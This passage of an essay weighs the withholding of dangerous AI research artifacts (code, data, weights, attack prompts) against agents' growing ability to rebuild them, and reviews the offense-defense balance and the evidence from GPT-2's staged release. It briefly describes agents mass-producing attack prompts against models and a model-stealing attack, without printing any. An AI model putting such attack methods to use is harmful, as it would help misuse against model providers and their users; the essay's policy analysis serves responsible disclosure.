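This is a problem for the compromise that conferences currently encourage. Authors who withhold code at NeurIPS usually describe the method in detail instead, but a better description makes withholding the code less useful. In time, authors who want to protect a dangerous method will have to cut the description too, and reviewers and readers will lose the evidence.

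Data is different because it can contain facts that appear nowhere in the paper. Even a skilled programmer cannot recover a molecule's measured toxicity from a sentence that says someone measured it. *RECLAIM* could not test this case because Salunkhe and colleagues left out papers whose data outsiders could not get, and counted material behind a sign-up form or permission request as unavailable.

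However, withholding protects some kinds of data better than others. Attack prompts are easy to replace, because an agent can produce thousands of new ones and keep those that work. The 300 virus questions in the earlier example fall in between. A model that could write them and answer them correctly would already have the knowledge their authors wanted to keep from criminals, so recreating the list would give its user little new information. Withholding the questions is therefore most useful while models still can't answer them.

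Model weights are hard to rebuild as long as the training data is private or the training is expensive. Better agents reduce the labor needed, but processor time still costs money. For models that are cheap to train, the current obstacle is the agents' competence. On the papers in *RECLAIM* with the largest computing budget, 96 processor-hours, agents succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts and used about 6 percent of the time they had. The full budget costs $192 at $2 an hour, so a more competent agent could remove most of the barrier to rebuilding these cheaper models. It would make much less difference to the $14 million run.

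Agents do even better when they start with working code. CORE-Bench tests agents on rerunning code that the benchmark's creators already knew worked, and Salunkhe and colleagues describe it as effectively saturated. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead studies how much agents help people replicate papers. Releasing code therefore still gives less skilled people a real advantage, so withholding a dangerous program is worthwhile, though that advantage is unlikely to last.

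### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Delay is only worthwhile if it hurts attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing research can help some people misuse a technology and help others protect against that misuse. Which effect is larger depends on factors such as whether an adequate defense is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the same thing without the paper.

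Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had borrowed their views on disclosure from computer security, where publishing a software flaw often favors the defense because the maker can fix the flaw and users can install the fix. They warn against assuming that the same holds for AI, and want the field to learn from more neighboring disciplines.

The cases in the previous section fit this reasoning fairly well. When Carlini and colleagues published their model-stealing method, a defense existed, only a few companies had to apply it, and another group had found the attack independently. All three facts favored publication. A convincing voice generator is nearly the opposite case. No patch can make people better at recognizing a fake call from a relative, and banks or phone companies would need years to change how they confirm a caller's identity.

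Rohlf's premise that attackers already have similar tools supports the opposing view, although he was writing about the Illinois preprint, not Shevlane and Dafoe. The premise would justify release if it were true of all attackers, but it may be true of only some. A state intelligence service could probably have built the Illinois group's agent in 2024, but a teenager with a grudge could not have, so a published prompt would have helped only the teenager.

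Defenders also differ in their access to withheld details. A few large AI companies can receive hazardous details in private, as OpenAI did from the Illinois group. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers has no such channel and may learn of an attack only when someone publishes it. Withholding the details from the public while sending them to known defenders therefore protects the users of well-connected companies better than it protects anyone else. This is the main practical drawback, and it grows as more organizations run their own models.

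### The evidence on actual misuse

OpenAI watched for misuse throughout GPT-2's staged release. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into people with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. They also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns.

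Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, including a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse in public forums. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. The researchers attributed the discussion to the media attention that followed the announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. If they were right, OpenAI's public warnings had attracted some of the people it was worried about. An author who describes a withheld artifact as extremely dangerous also risks attracting people who want to misuse it.

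In November, the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that withholding worked, because the smaller models had been public for months and the monitoring turned up no misuse of those either. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still hard to make a language model produce convincing messages consistently without human supervision, so GPT-2 may not have been useful enough to criminals. Their partners at Cornell also found that each increase in model size did less to improve how well the text fooled people, which suggests that the withheld versions were little more dangerous than those already available.

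The monitoring could not cover private channels, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-level groups were difficult to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, but they did not know for what purpose. Their report also came out at the same time as the full model, so it could not record how people used that model after its release.

AI companies could collect better evidence. A company that has received withheld attack prompts in confidence could search its own logs for similar ones and note how long after the paper's publication they first appeared. It could then compare this delay with the delay for attacks that were published in full. The comparison would miss anyone who used a different company's model or a downloaded one, and the two groups would differ somewhat because authors tend to withhold the more dangerous prompts. But it would give an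 estimate, in days, of how much protection withholding provides, at least for prompts.
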